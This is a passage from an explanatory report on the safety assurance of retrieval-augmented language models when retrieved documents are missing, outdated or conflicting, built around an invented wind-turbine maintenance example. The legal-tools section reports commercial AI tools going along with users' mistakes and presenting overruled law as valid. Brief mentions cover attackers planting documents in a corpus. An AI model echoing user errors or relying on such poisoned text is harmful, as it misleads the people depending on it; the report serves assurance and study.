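# Assurance of retrieval-augmented language models when retrieved documents are missing, irrelevant or wrong

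## How retrieval-augmented models work and what assurance requires of them

A retrieval-augmented language model combines a search engine with a language model, which is a program trained on a great deal of text to write text. When someone asks a question, the system searches a collection of documents and puts the passages it finds into the model's prompt with the question. The model then writes an answer from those passages. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the technique its name, usually shortened to RAG.

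Model memory ("parametric knowledge" in the papers) is what a model can answer from training alone. It stops growing when training ends, and it never included a company's private files. RAG is attractive because people can change the document collection, or corpus, at any time without retraining the model, but the answers then depend on how well they maintain the corpus.

Assurance means giving people good grounds to rely on a system for a particular job. For a RAG system, those grounds have to cover the search and the documents as well as the model, because a fault in any of them can make an answer wrong even if it reads well.

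### One question, followed through

Take an invented assistant that answers wind-turbine technicians from maintenance manuals. A technician at a turbine of type K4 asks: "How do I isolate the power before I open the converter cabinet?" To isolate the power is to disconnect every supply and lock it off, so that nothing in the cabinet is live. The converter, which matches the generator's output to the grid, contains capacitors that hold their charge for a while after switch-off, so the procedure includes a wait. Revision 4 of the manual gives 15 minutes. Revision 3, which the manufacturer has withdrawn, gave 5. (Both figures are illustrative.)

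Most of the processing happens before anyone asks a question. Software converts the manuals to plain text and splits them into passages. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares passages of 80 to 140 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), discards very short fragments, and records for each setting whether the answer is still present after splitting. If it isn't, no search can find it. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that cuts at a fixed length also fall in the middle of a thought. In a manual, the cut might fall between the line that names the turbine and the step that gives the waiting time, leaving a passage that gives the waiting time without naming the turbine.

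An embedding model, itself a neural network, then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers (384 of them in the *Systems-Level Analysis*). Training has arranged matters so that texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. When the technician's question arrives, the system turns that into a vector too, and the retriever, the component that selects and ranks passages, scores each passage *d* against the question *q* by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up:

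$$s(q,d)=\sum_i q_i d_i$$

With vectors of length 1, this is the cosine of the angle between them. For example, with two numbers per vector instead of 384, suppose the question is (0.6, 0.8), a passage on isolating the converter is (0.8, 0.6) and a passage on painting the tower is (1, 0). The first passage scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the second 0.6, so the isolation passage ranks higher. The retriever keeps the *k* highest-scoring passages, often five or ten.

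That sum does not take account of a document's truth or date. Revisions 3 and 4 are nearly the same text, so they score nearly the same, and either may rank first. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) attributes existing systems' poor results on version-sensitive questions to retrieving similar text without checking whether it is still valid.

Keyword search is the older alternative. Its standard formula, BM25, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. When Lewis and colleagues replaced their vector search with BM25, exact-match accuracy on real search-engine questions fell from 44.0% to 31.8%, but BM25 did slightly better at checking factual claims, which are full of names. Tang and colleagues consider it the safer choice for identifiers and other rare tokens, which in a turbine manual would mean fault codes and part numbers. Many systems run both searches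 and merge the rankings.

The system now pastes the *k* passages, called the context, into the prompt with the question, usually with an instruction to answer only from them. The model writes its answer token by token, influenced by the context and by its own memory, and nothing in the usual design forces it to use the context. Memory can sometimes make up for failed retrieval. Lewis and colleagues' system still answered 11.8% of the search-engine questions correctly when no retrieved document contained the answer. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, therefore go slightly too far when they write that a model cannot compensate for relevant information the retriever missed, but they are close to right for a private manual. Memory can also do harm there, because the model was trained on plenty of text about isolating converters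 in general and can produce a fluent procedure that isn't specific to any turbine.

Newer "agentic" systems let the model decide whether to search, how to word the search and when to stop. The stages stay the same, but the model can now also fail by stopping the search too early.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends storing timestamps with the passages and logging which documents, in which versions, the system retrieved for each answer. This matters a great deal for assurance because, without the log, nobody can establish after an accident which manual the system retrieved for the technician.

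### Recall and faithfulness

Recall at *k* is the share of questions for which the needed passage is among the first *k* retrieved:

$$\text{recall at } k=\frac{\text{questions whose needed passage ranks in the top } k}{\text{all questions}}$$

Recall at k is the share of cases in which the right passage is among the top k results. Search researchers also use "recall" for the share of all relevant passages that a search returns, which is the same when a single passage holds the answer. In Lewis and colleagues' claim-checking task, the top-ranked document came from an article that annotators had marked as evidence 71% of the time (recall at 1), and at least one of the top ten did 90% of the time (recall at 10). These figures are generous, because a passage from the right article is not always the right passage.

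If the turbine assistant has a recall at 5 of 0.95 (an illustrative figure), the model answers 50 of every 1,000 questions without the passage it needs. A larger *k* can only raise recall, but it also lengthens the context, and models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long context. Recall also does not measure what else is in the top *k*, so a search that returns revision 4 together with revision 3 counts as a full success.

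Faithfulness is how closely the answer agrees with the context. Kim and colleagues describe the common way to compute it, which is to break the answer into single statements, have a second language model judge whether the retrieved passages support each one, and calculate the share that are supported.

Suppose the retriever returns only revision 3, and the assistant tells the technician to open the main breaker, lock it, wait 5 minutes and test for voltage. The context supports all four statements, so faithfulness is 4/4 = 1. But the 5-minute wait is wrong for this turbine, and following it puts the technician's hands near charged capacitors. If a different model, given the same context, wrote 15 minutes from memory, its answer would be true but its faithfulness would be only 3/4. The metric ranks the dangerous answer above the safe one because it is designed to measure whether the context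 supports an answer, not whether the answer is true.

The experiment that shows the effect most cleanly is also one of the oldest. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each one, first with a 2016 copy of Wikipedia as the corpus and then with a 2018 copy. With matching years it answered 70% and 68% correctly. With the 2016 corpus and the office-holders of 2018, it answered 4% correctly. They took this as good news, because it shows that one can update the system by replacing its documents, and so it does. It shows just as well that a system with an old corpus gives old answers. (Their generator was tiny by present standards, so the 4% is no guide to how current models behave.)

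*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) acknowledges that its faithfulness checker can miss errors that incorrect passages consistently support, and can flag true statements that are missing from the context. Definitions of faithfulness also differ. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the scoring tool counted an answer as faithful if it did not contradict the context. A model with no context scored 0.978, higher than every version with retrieval (0.893 to 0.902), because there was nothing to contradict.

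The obvious fix is to grade correctness separately. *RAGtifier* (2025), an entry in a RAG competition, scores agreement with a reference answer separately from grounding in the passages. The 5-minute answer in the technician example would fail the first test and pass the second. This works only if the reference answer is current. If a tester wrote it from the outdated revision 3, the wrong answer would pass both.

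### The states of the context

Four states are worth telling apart, and the manuals supply an example of each.

| State of the context | What the model receives | Example for the technician's question |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | The needed evidence, with nothing false and little that distracts | The revision 4 isolation procedure for the K4 converter |
| Insufficient | Text that does not allow an answer | The first half of that procedure, cut off before the waiting time |
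| Distracting | Passages that resemble the needed evidence but do not answer the question | The isolation procedure for the converter of the older K3 turbine |
| False or conflicting | Wrong or outdated statements, or passages that contradict one another | Revision 3 alone; or revisions 3 and 4 together, with 5 minutes in one and 15 in the other (illustrative figures) |

"Degraded context" covers every state in the table except the first row. The states can overlap. The K3 procedure makes the context distracting when it is retrieved alongside the right procedure, and also insufficient when it is retrieved alone. Each state describes a context in relation to a particular question, so the same K3 procedure is sound context for a technician working on a K3.

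Retrieving the right documents does not guarantee a correct answer. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) assumes a perfect retriever throughout and still notes that RAG carries no statistical guarantee of factual output. Retrieving false information can leave the user worse off than not searching at all. *FAITH* (2026) uses the label "misleading override" for cases in which a model first answered correctly, then changed to a wrong answer when given passages with misleading content.

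For assurance, the states differ most in how they can be detected. A careful reader can often see from the passages that the waiting time is missing or that two passages disagree. But when revision 3 is the only revision retrieved, recognizing that it is out of date requires information from outside the text, such as a register of valid revisions.

Retrieved documents are usually missing, irrelevant or wrong by accident, for example because of a bad scan, an uncleaned archive or a revision that reached the server late. An attacker can cause the same problems deliberately by planting or altering a document, and can choose which questions to affect, so failure rates from ordinary use don't give an upper bound on the risk from attacks.

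### Assurance cases and their notation

In industries where failures can kill people, the case for relying on a system is usually set out in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptable for a stated use. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes the UK defence standard, which requires a system to be "acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment". The paper dates the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The offshore oil and railway industries adopted it after disasters of their own. Regulators moved from prescribing designs to setting goals, and operators had to argue that they had met them.

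For the turbine assistant, the *claim* might be that it gives no isolation procedure that leaves a part live. A part left live is the hazard, a state of the system that can lead to harm. The *stated use* limits the claim to trained technicians working on K3 and K4 turbines. The *evidence* would include retrieval tests and records of manual revisions, and the *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. An *assumption* is something the case relies on without proving, for example that technicians always test for voltage before they touch a conductor. If crews start to skip that test on cold mornings, the case fails even though the software hasn't changed. For this sort of reason, Habli and colleagues insist that a safety case cover the whole system, including people, and not just the AI model.

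Engineers commonly draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has six core elements. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the notation.

| Element | Shape | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The assistant gives no isolation procedure that leaves a part live |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How lower goals support a higher one | Argument over each state of the context |
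| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Retrieval test report, K4 manuals |
| Context | Rounded box | Scope or background | Use by trained technicians on K3 and K4 turbines |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement deliberately left unsupported | Technicians test for voltage first |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for a claim or strategy | Each state needs different safeguards |

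A GSN "context" element is unrelated to the retrieved passages that RAG engineers call context. Lines with solid arrowheads mean "supported by", and lines with hollow ones mean "in the context of". GSN does not allow loops, so no goal can support itself. A hollow diamond under a goal marks an argument that has yet to be developed.

Placing two goals under a third in a diagram means claiming that if both are true, the third is true. That claim fails when the two goals are "the retriever finds the needed passage" and "the answer is faithful to the context", and the third is "the answer is correct". The retriever can return revisions 3 and 4 of a document together, and the model can copy the outdated revision 3. Both lower goals then hold, but the answer is wrong. The argument is missing at least a goal about the validity of the documents. GSN makes such a gap easier to see but does not close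 it. The Working Group itself stresses that drawing an argument in the notation does not establish that the argument is true.

There are doubts about safety cases in general. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft exposed the risk that they become paperwork. Habli and colleagues, who advocate safety cases, accept that industries adopted them because they seemed sensible, not because there was conclusive evidence that they work.

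### Good averages and bad documents

A developer who wants evidence for the turbine assistant will naturally start by measuring the percentage of test questions it answers correctly when given the right manuals. A good average score on this test is weak evidence of how the assistant will perform when retrieval fails, and its errors in those cases may be the ones that hurt someone.

Write π for the share of questions that meet a given state of the context, and *a* for the accuracy in that state. Overall accuracy is the weighted sum

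$$A=\sum_{s}\pi_s a_s$$

Suppose 96% of the technicians' questions get sound context, with 98% of answers correct, and 4% get degraded context, with 40% correct (all four figures are illustrative). Overall accuracy is then 95.7%, and a test on clean documents alone would give 98%, but the 4% of questions with degraded context produce 56% of all the wrong answers. The weights π are part of the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of question and each state of the context occurs in real use, and they can't be estimated from a clean test set. They also change over time. In the week after the manufacturer issues revision 4, degraded context could be the normal state for every question about isolation.

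*IRB* (2026) tested a range of models and reports that all of them did well when every needed document was among the first five retrieved, but that correctness fell sharply when retrieval went wrong.

Ordinary test sets can miss this in several ways. Kim and colleagues observe that a test suite may score well even though its questions keep retrieving the same few popular documents. In their example, the answers score perfectly on faithfulness, but the questions retrieve only 3 of the 100 passages in the corpus. Tang and colleagues note that scoring only final answers does not distinguish evidence the retriever never found from evidence the model ignored, and these failures need different repairs. They add that the most widely used public benchmarks rely on fixed corpora older than the models under test, so part of every score comes from model memory, and no question tests whether a system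 has kept its index up to date.

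## Where retrieval goes wrong and how the error reaches the user

A retrieval-augmented system can lose or spoil the evidence for an answer at five points before the model starts writing. The table traces the technician's question about the K4 converter through these points. All procedures and waiting times in the table are illustrative.

| Stage | What fails | What the model receives | In the technician's case |
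|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | A document is outdated, wrong or missing | False text, or the nearest substitute for the missing text | Nobody uploaded revision 4, so the search returns revision 3 with its 5-minute wait |
| Splitting | A rule loses its exception, or a step loses its heading | A passage that looks complete and isn't | The 15-minute wait arrives without the next sentence, which requires an hour if the discharge circuit has failed |
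| Query | Typing errors, padding or vague wording | Passages on a neighbouring subject | "isolat convertr" brings up a page on converter cooling |
| Ranking | The needed passage scores below the cut-off | Close relatives of the needed passage | Five K3 procedures fill all five places |
| Packing | The retriever finds the passage, but the prompt has no room for it | Less than the retrieval log records | Revision 4 ranks fifth, and the prompt is full after four passages |

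### Faults before the search: corpus and splitting

A retriever cannot return a document that is not in the corpus. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, saw the effect in Ask Practical Law AI, a commercial research tool for lawyers. It searched only articles by its publisher's own legal writers, with no direct access to cases or statutes, and gave incomplete answers (a category that includes refusals) to 62% of their questions. A refusal at least shows the user that something is missing. It is worse when the retriever supplies a poor substitute. Unless a developer sets a minimum score, it returns the *k* highest-scoring passages, however poor they are, so if revision 4 of a document is missing, the user can get a confident answer based on revision 3.

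Old documents cannot always be deleted. Legal databases keep overruled cases because lawyers need them, and a service company may keep withdrawn manuals to investigate old accidents. Magesh and colleagues observe that evaluations of general-purpose RAG systems often assume that every document in the corpus is true and applicable. That assumption fails for case law and for an archive of manuals.

Splitting documents into passages can lose an answer before any search takes place. In Bharath Muthyam's *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, this happened for 23 of the 500 test questions when passages were 80 tokens long, and for 3 when they were 140. Muthyam checked only for the words of the answer, so a manual would pass if "15 minutes" survived but the exception to it had moved into the next passage. For procedures, a count like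 this is therefore a lower limit on the harm.

An answer from Ask Practical Law AI shows how an exception can be lost. When asked whether a person under a domestic-violence restraining order could be barred from buying a gun in the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals region, the tool said yes and cited an article. The article describes the federal ban but then reports that the Fifth Circuit's court had held it unconstitutional, which was accurate at the time. Magesh and colleagues could see which article the tool had retrieved but not which parts of it the model had received, so nobody outside the company can tell whether splitting the article removed the second statement or the model failed to use it.

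The usual remedy is to let neighbouring passages overlap. *RAGuard* (Walker, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025), a study of retrieval for offshore wind maintenance, puts the typical overlap at 25% to 50% of a passage. Overlap helps when an exception directly follows its rule, but not when the exception is in a safety chapter forty pages earlier.

### The technician's wording

People who type in a hurry, with gloves on or in a second language may misspell words or phrase questions unclearly. In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) measured how changes in wording and spelling affect search. The questions came from three public datasets: Natural Questions (real Google queries), HotpotQA (questions that need facts from several passages) and BioASQ (biomedical questions). The language model GPT-4o rewrote each question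 with padding, in a more formal tone, or more vaguely. For example, the vague version of "When does the Cannes film festival take place" was "When might the Cannes Film Festival be held?" Separate software added typos to 10% or 25% of the words by replacing letters with those on adjacent keys. Each of the five treatments produced five variants of every question.

They ran the variants through four retrievers, two that compare vectors and two versions of the keyword formula BM25. These are the recalls at 5, in percent, for the vector retriever BGE and for BM25 on document text:

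| Questions, retriever | Original | Formal | Padded | Vague | 10% typos | 25% typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, BGE | 64.6 | 61.7 | 55.1 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 34.4 |
| Natural Questions, BM25 | 35.9 | 32.8 | 23.6 | 23.6 | 25.9 | 17.1 |
| HotpotQA, BGE | 71.8 | 69.3 | 66.9 | 64.5 | 62.9 | 47.8 |
| HotpotQA, BM25 | 60.8 | 54.2 | 44.7 | 49.4 | 54.3 | 41.9 |
| BioASQ, BGE | 36.1 | 34.8 | 33.0 | 30.2 | 30.4 | 27.8 |
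| BioASQ, BM25 | 45.2 | 37.9 | 25.0 | 33.4 | 35.9 | 29.9 |

A more formal tone in the query reduces BGE's performance only slightly. Padding the query with extra words cut the recall of BM25 keyword search by almost half on the biomedical questions, presumably because every added word matches some other document. A technician who types a paragraph about the weather and the fault history before the question causes the same problem.

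Perçin and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that keyword search withstands typing errors better than vector search. At 25% typos, BM25 keyword search lost fewer percentage points of recall than the BGE vector model on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, but it had started lower. As a share of its original recall, it lost more than BGE on Natural Questions (52% against 47%) and on BioASQ (34% against 23%). This matters for a maintenance assistant because the case for keyword search there rests on fault codes and part numbers, and a mistyped fault code matches either nothing or a different fault.

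The wording of the question also goes into the prompt, so a badly worded question can harm both the retrieval and the model's use of what was retrieved. When the experimenters supplied the right documents directly, the models mostly recovered from typing errors, especially at the 10% level, which suggests that typos mainly harm the search. Vague wording lowered the models' scores even when they had the right documents. On BioASQ, padding and vagueness made the final answers much worse although BGE's recall barely changed.

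The three models in these experiments were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Stronger models probably cope better with a badly worded question, but they cannot correct a search that has already failed to find the right documents. Perçin and colleagues left out query rewriting, in which a model corrects or rewords the question before the search, so systems with that step may be less affected. Spelling correction alone is risky in a technical field because correctors mishandle specialist terms.

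### Better retrieval scores, worse answers

After the query is sent, the needed passage can still rank too low or be left out of the prompt. Muthyam counts a retrieval failure if no retrieved passage came from the right source paragraph, a packing failure if the finished prompt doesn't contain the text of the answer, and a generation failure if the evidence was in the prompt but the model's reply doesn't match the reference answer. Retrieval failures need a better index, packing failures need a larger prompt or shorter passages, and generation failures need a better model or better instructions.

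He kept the 500 questions and a corpus of 20,958 paragraphs fixed and varied the passage length, the number of passages *k* and the re-sorting of results. Averaged over the settings without artificial noise, the results (in percent, except for length) were:

| *k* | Right paragraph retrieved | Answer text in prompt | Exact match | Prompt length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6 | 69.9 | 45.5 | 242 |
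| 3 | 77.8 | 74.9 | 48.1 | 341 |
| 4 | 80.7 | 77.8 | 40.8 | 425 |
| 5 | 83.4 | 79.6 | 36.7 | 470 |

Both retrieval columns rise from the top of the table to the bottom, while the answers improve once and then get worse. The contrast is sharpest with 120-token passages, where going from three passages to five raised the share of prompts that contained the answer from 76.6% to 81.8% but lowered exact matches from 49.6% to 19.6%. By subtraction, at least 62% of the questions with five passages had the answer in the prompt and still got a reply that did not match it, compared with at least 27% with three. A developer who tuned this system on retrieval scores would have picked the setting with the worse answers.

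Muthyam offers two explanations for the drops, overload from too much text and truncation, and truncation seems more likely for the worst ones. His model, the small FLAN-T5-base, accepted 512 tokens, and his prompt template put the question after the passages. If the software cut an overlong prompt at the end, it cut off the question. Overload would also not explain why the scores vary so erratically. With 140-token passages, exact matches were 26.0% at *k* = 4 and 45.4% at *k* = 5. Current models accept far longer prompts, so they should not show a drop of this size. But the builders of any system with a fixed context limit still need to know what it cuts when a prompt is too long.

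His packing figure should also be read with care, because it counts every question whose answer is absent from the prompt, including those for which the retriever never found the right paragraph. Most of the gap between the first two columns of results also has causes other than packing. At *k* = 2 the passages fit with room to spare, but the gap is already 2.7 points because the retriever sometimes finds the right paragraph but the wrong piece of it. At *k* = 5 the gap is 3.8 points, so packing probably accounts for about one point in this experiment.

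Muthyam found that re-sorting the retrieved passages changed almost nothing, plausibly because his second sorting used nearly the same similarity measure as the first, as he suggests. Re-sorting that way would not separate the two revisions of the turbine manual either.

In a further set of runs, he replaced each retrieved passage with a random one, with a probability of 10%, 20% or 30%. As the probability rose from 10% to 30%, the share of questions with the right paragraph fell from 71.1% to 56.1%, and the average word overlap between reply and reference (the F1 score) fell from 0.548 to 0.442, with no threshold at which the system collapsed. Random passages are an easy test, however, because a page on an unrelated subject is easier to ignore than the K3 procedure.

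The turbine assistant's recall should therefore be measured on the prompt the model receives, because the retriever's log would record revision 4 as found even on the day the prompt had no room for it.

### Reserved places for safety passages

A technician who asks how to do a job rarely asks what could go wrong, and similarity search looks for text that resembles the question as worded. To test this, Walker and colleagues at the University of Hull wrote 100 questions about offshore wind maintenance. They paired each question with the passage that gives the correct procedure and with the relevant excerpts from two sets of regulations, one on work equipment and one on work at height.

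Recall is measured separately for procedures and safety excerpts. Technical Recall at K is ordinary recall at *k* for the procedure. Safety Recall at K is the share of questions for which the prompt contains at least one of the required safety excerpts. Ordinary vector retrieval reached 92.5% on Technical Recall and about 4% on Safety Recall. The experiment does not isolate the reason, but it is probably that a question about a gearbox filter shares its subject with the gearbox manual and has almost nothing in common with a regulation that covers work equipment in general. Pages of the manual would then outrank the regulation, even though the regulation applies to the job.

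RAGuard keeps safety documents in an index of their own and sends each question to both indexes. It then reserves places in the prompt:

$$K = k_{\text{know}} + k_{\text{safe}}$$

With five places, for example, the two best passages from the manuals fill two and the three best from the safety documents fill the other three, so the two sources no longer compete for places. A variant called SafetyClamp fetches a larger pool of at least 25 candidates and fills the reserved places in the same way. It can also leave some places open for the highest-scoring remaining passages from either index.

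With vector retrieval, RAGuard raised Safety Recall to 52% and SafetyClamp raised it to 44%, but both lowered Technical Recall, from 92.5% to 66.5% with RAGuard and to 79.0% with SafetyClamp. Out of 1,000 questions, RAGuard would miss the needed procedure for 335, compared with 75 for ordinary retrieval. This loss is partly due to the experimental setup, which allowed at most ten passages and assumed a model that reads 4,096 tokens. With a longer prompt, a developer could add safety passages without removing passages from the manuals, but the extra text might distract the model more.

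The scores were much lower when Walker and colleagues counted only prompts that held *every* required safety excerpt. RAGuard achieved this for 7% of questions and SafetyClamp for 6%. The researchers suggest providing more places for safety excerpts, repeating the search until nothing is missing, or adding a separate check after retrieval. Another option, which they did not test, is to store each procedure with its warnings so that the search cannot return one without the other.

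The direction of the effect is believable, but its size is uncertain because another set of results in the same paper appears inconsistent. Those results give a Safety Recall of 92% for RAGuard and 95% for SafetyClamp, although RAGuard had seven safety places and SafetyClamp had five, with none left open. Under the paper's own formulas, five places cannot catch more than seven from the same ranking. The experiments also did not examine any generated answers.

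RAGuard guarantees by construction that every prompt contains three passages from the safety index. An assurance case has to keep this separate from the claim that every prompt contains the warning needed for the job, which was false about half the time even on the lenient score.

### Errors in commercial legal tools

Most published figures on retrieval faults come from laboratory set-ups, but Magesh and colleagues tested three products that lawyers were paying for: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They registered a set of 202 questions in advance, put them to each product between March and May 2024, and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's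 tool on one in three, although vendors had advertised that retrieval nearly eliminated the problem.

The tools listed the documents they had retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could compare the documents with the answers and assign likely causes. They assigned some answers more than one cause, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

| Contributing cause, share of hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
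|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source does not apply (wrong court, wrong statute, overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model misread or misreasoned | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defines "moral turpitude", a similar-sounding but unrelated term. Asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, it cited a case on tax court deadlines. In another answer, it presented an overruled decision as good law and cited the case that overruled it as support. These are the same kinds of error as in the K3 procedure and withdrawn revision 3 examples. A stronger model should make fewer reasoning errors, but it cannot use a case that the retriever missed.

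Westlaw's tool repeatedly stated propositions from overruled cases without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the product wrote the statement first, added citations afterwards, and left out any citation that its database flagged as overruled. If so, the safeguard removed the citation that could have alerted the user and left the error in place. A maintenance assistant would have the same flaw if it hid withdrawn manuals from its source list while their text still reached the prompt.

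LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises lawyers to read these old figures with caution because the products have since changed. Magesh and colleagues noticed answers changing even during the study. They also deliberately chose hard questions, so their rates do not estimate how often a lawyer encounters an error in ordinary use.

Vals AI's newer *VLAIR* report on legal research (October 2025) tested three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a control group of lawyers on 200 US legal questions. The four AI products scored within four points of one another, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Alexi's own press release reports 80% accuracy for its product and 71% for the lawyers. *VLAIR* does not show whether the tools from 2024 have improved, because the market leaders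 were absent, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out. Identifying the applicable sources also remained difficult. *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* lists questions that span several jurisdictions among those the systems handled badly, and for such questions text similarity is a poor guide to which rule applies.

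The lawyers' 71% is also relevant to the turbine assistant, because a technician without the assistant would look in a binder, which may also contain revision 3.

### From a wrong passage to an injury

A wrong answer causes harm only when someone acts on it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method for tracing how the answer leads to harm. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. Analysts first identify the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then diagram who or what controls each process and with what feedback, list the control actions that would be unsafe, and work out how each could occur.

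A statement of an unsafe control action always names a controller, a type, an action and the circumstances that make it unsafe. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) gives the example of a computer (controller) that provides (type) the shift-to-Park command (action) while the car is moving (circumstances). For the turbine, the unsafe control action is the technician opening the converter cabinet while the capacitors are charged. The breaker has worked, the retriever has returned the most similar text, and the model has copied it faithfully. The analyst then asks why a competent technician would open the cabinet too early. An obvious explanation is that the technician believes the wait is over, and each row of the fault table at the start of this section is one way to arrive at that belief.

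Charnetzki and Pomales (2025), in *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, applied STPA to retrieval-augmented systems in general. They work at MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for government, and prepared the analysis for a testing office in the Department of Defense. They model a chain of events in which a user enters a query, the system generates an output, the user acts or decides, and harm may follow. The chain can be stopped before the user acts if the user or an automatic check detects that the output is bad, and the user then overrides it or falls back on something else.

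They derive six scenarios from this chain and rate each for technical risk (how common the hazard is likely to be) and for the severity of its effect on the mission. The ratings apply to their worked example, in which a fictional business analyst uses the system to spot industry trends. The last column applies the scenarios to the turbine assistant.

| Scenario | Technical risk | Severity | Turbine version |
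|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious user obtains malicious content | High | Moderate | Someone gets instructions for defeating a safety interlock |
| A user engages in unauthorised use | Low | Moderate | A contractor without electrical training plans high-voltage work with it |
| A harmless prompt yields unacceptable content | Low | Low | An answer discloses another customer's site data |
| Poor output goes undetected | High | High | The 5-minute wait passes for the current one |
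| The user cannot correct poor output | Low | High | The technician doubts the answer but has no phone signal and no manual |
| The user relies on the system too much or too little | Moderate | Moderate | Crews stop opening the manual, or never open the assistant |

Undetected poor output is the only scenario rated high on both scales. Charnetzki and Pomales publish the questions behind the rating but no written justification. The questions cover whether the tasks are complex, whether the documents contradict one another, whether they answer the query directly or leave the system to infer, and how users will judge the quality of an answer. For an analyst who pulls trends out of many conflicting sources, the answers point towards frequent errors that are hard to spot, and senior managers act on the result. The rating may also be high because, as the chain suggests, an override button or a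 telephone hotline doesn't help a user who sees nothing wrong.

The technician's case scores differently on some of these questions. Looking up a waiting time needs little reasoning, and the manual answers the question directly, so strict control of revisions might reduce the technical risk to moderate. Severity stays high because the loss is an injury. The question about judging quality is harder to answer. A technician can notice that a procedure is for the K3 if the answer displays the turbine type. To notice that it comes from revision 3, the technician needs to see the revision number and know that revision 4 exists. If packing has dropped a passage, the technician can't tell from the screen that anything is missing.

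Putting numbers on the chain shows where protection comes from. Suppose technicians ask 1,000 isolation questions a year, 4% of the answers give the outdated wait, technicians notice a quarter of those, and crews skip the voltage test on 2% of jobs (all illustrative figures). The expected number of times a year that someone reaches into the cabinet after too short a wait, with no test, is

$$1000 \times 0.04 \times 0.75 \times 0.02 = 0.6$$

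Almost all of the protection in this calculation comes from the voltage test, which is not part of the software. The multiplication is also valid only if the failures are independent, and they may well not be. A technician who trusts the assistant enough to ignore the revision number may also be more likely to skip the test, in which case the true figure is higher.

The 25% detection rate is the number a developer is least likely to have. Faithfulness and recall scores don't measure it because they evaluate the system without its user. Charnetzki and Pomales recommend tests with users alongside the usual metrics for this scenario. For the turbine assistant, that could mean giving working technicians answers on a training rig, some with the 5-minute wait planted, and counting how many of those they question.

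## What models do when the evidence is missing or buried among similar passages

*Where Does Robustness Live?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model given poor context needs one of two abilities, depending on whether the passages contain the answer. If they don't, the model should decline to answer. If they do, it should pick out the answer and ignore the rest. These abilities conflict, because a model trained to decline may disregard useful evidence, and a model trained to search for an answer may give one that the passages don't support.

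### Sufficient and insufficient context

Suppose the retriever returns only the first half of the K4 isolation procedure, which stops before the waiting time the technician asked about. Every sentence is relevant, but the passage doesn't answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) base *Sufficient Context* on this difference between relevance and sufficiency. They call a context sufficient if the information in it supports a plausible answer to the question. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. A reader may combine facts from several passages but may not assume a link that none of them states. If the passages offer two plausible answers, the context is sufficient only if it also shows which one applies.

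Under this definition, context can be sufficient without being true. Revision 3 alone is sufficient for the technician's question, even though its 5-minute wait is outdated (the turbine figures are all illustrative). Revisions 3 and 4 together are insufficient because they contradict each other, unless a passage shows which one is valid. A sufficiency check will therefore not catch the outdated manual when it is retrieved without revision 4.

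To test whether software can label contexts as sufficient or insufficient, the researchers had people label 115 question-context pairs. The best automatic rater was Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted with one worked example and instructions to list the smaller questions on which the answer depends, answer each from the passages, and then give a verdict. It agreed with the human labels on 93% of the pairs, although with so few pairs the true rate could be anywhere from about 87% to 96%. Searching the context for the reference answer agreed with the human labels on 81%, but a deployed system has no reference answer to search for. The published scores imply that the Gemini rater labelled about 4 of 53 insufficient contexts as sufficient, which is the more dangerous type of error.

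On the human-labelled questions, five models gave these results, in percent:

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Declined | Wrong | Insufficient: correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
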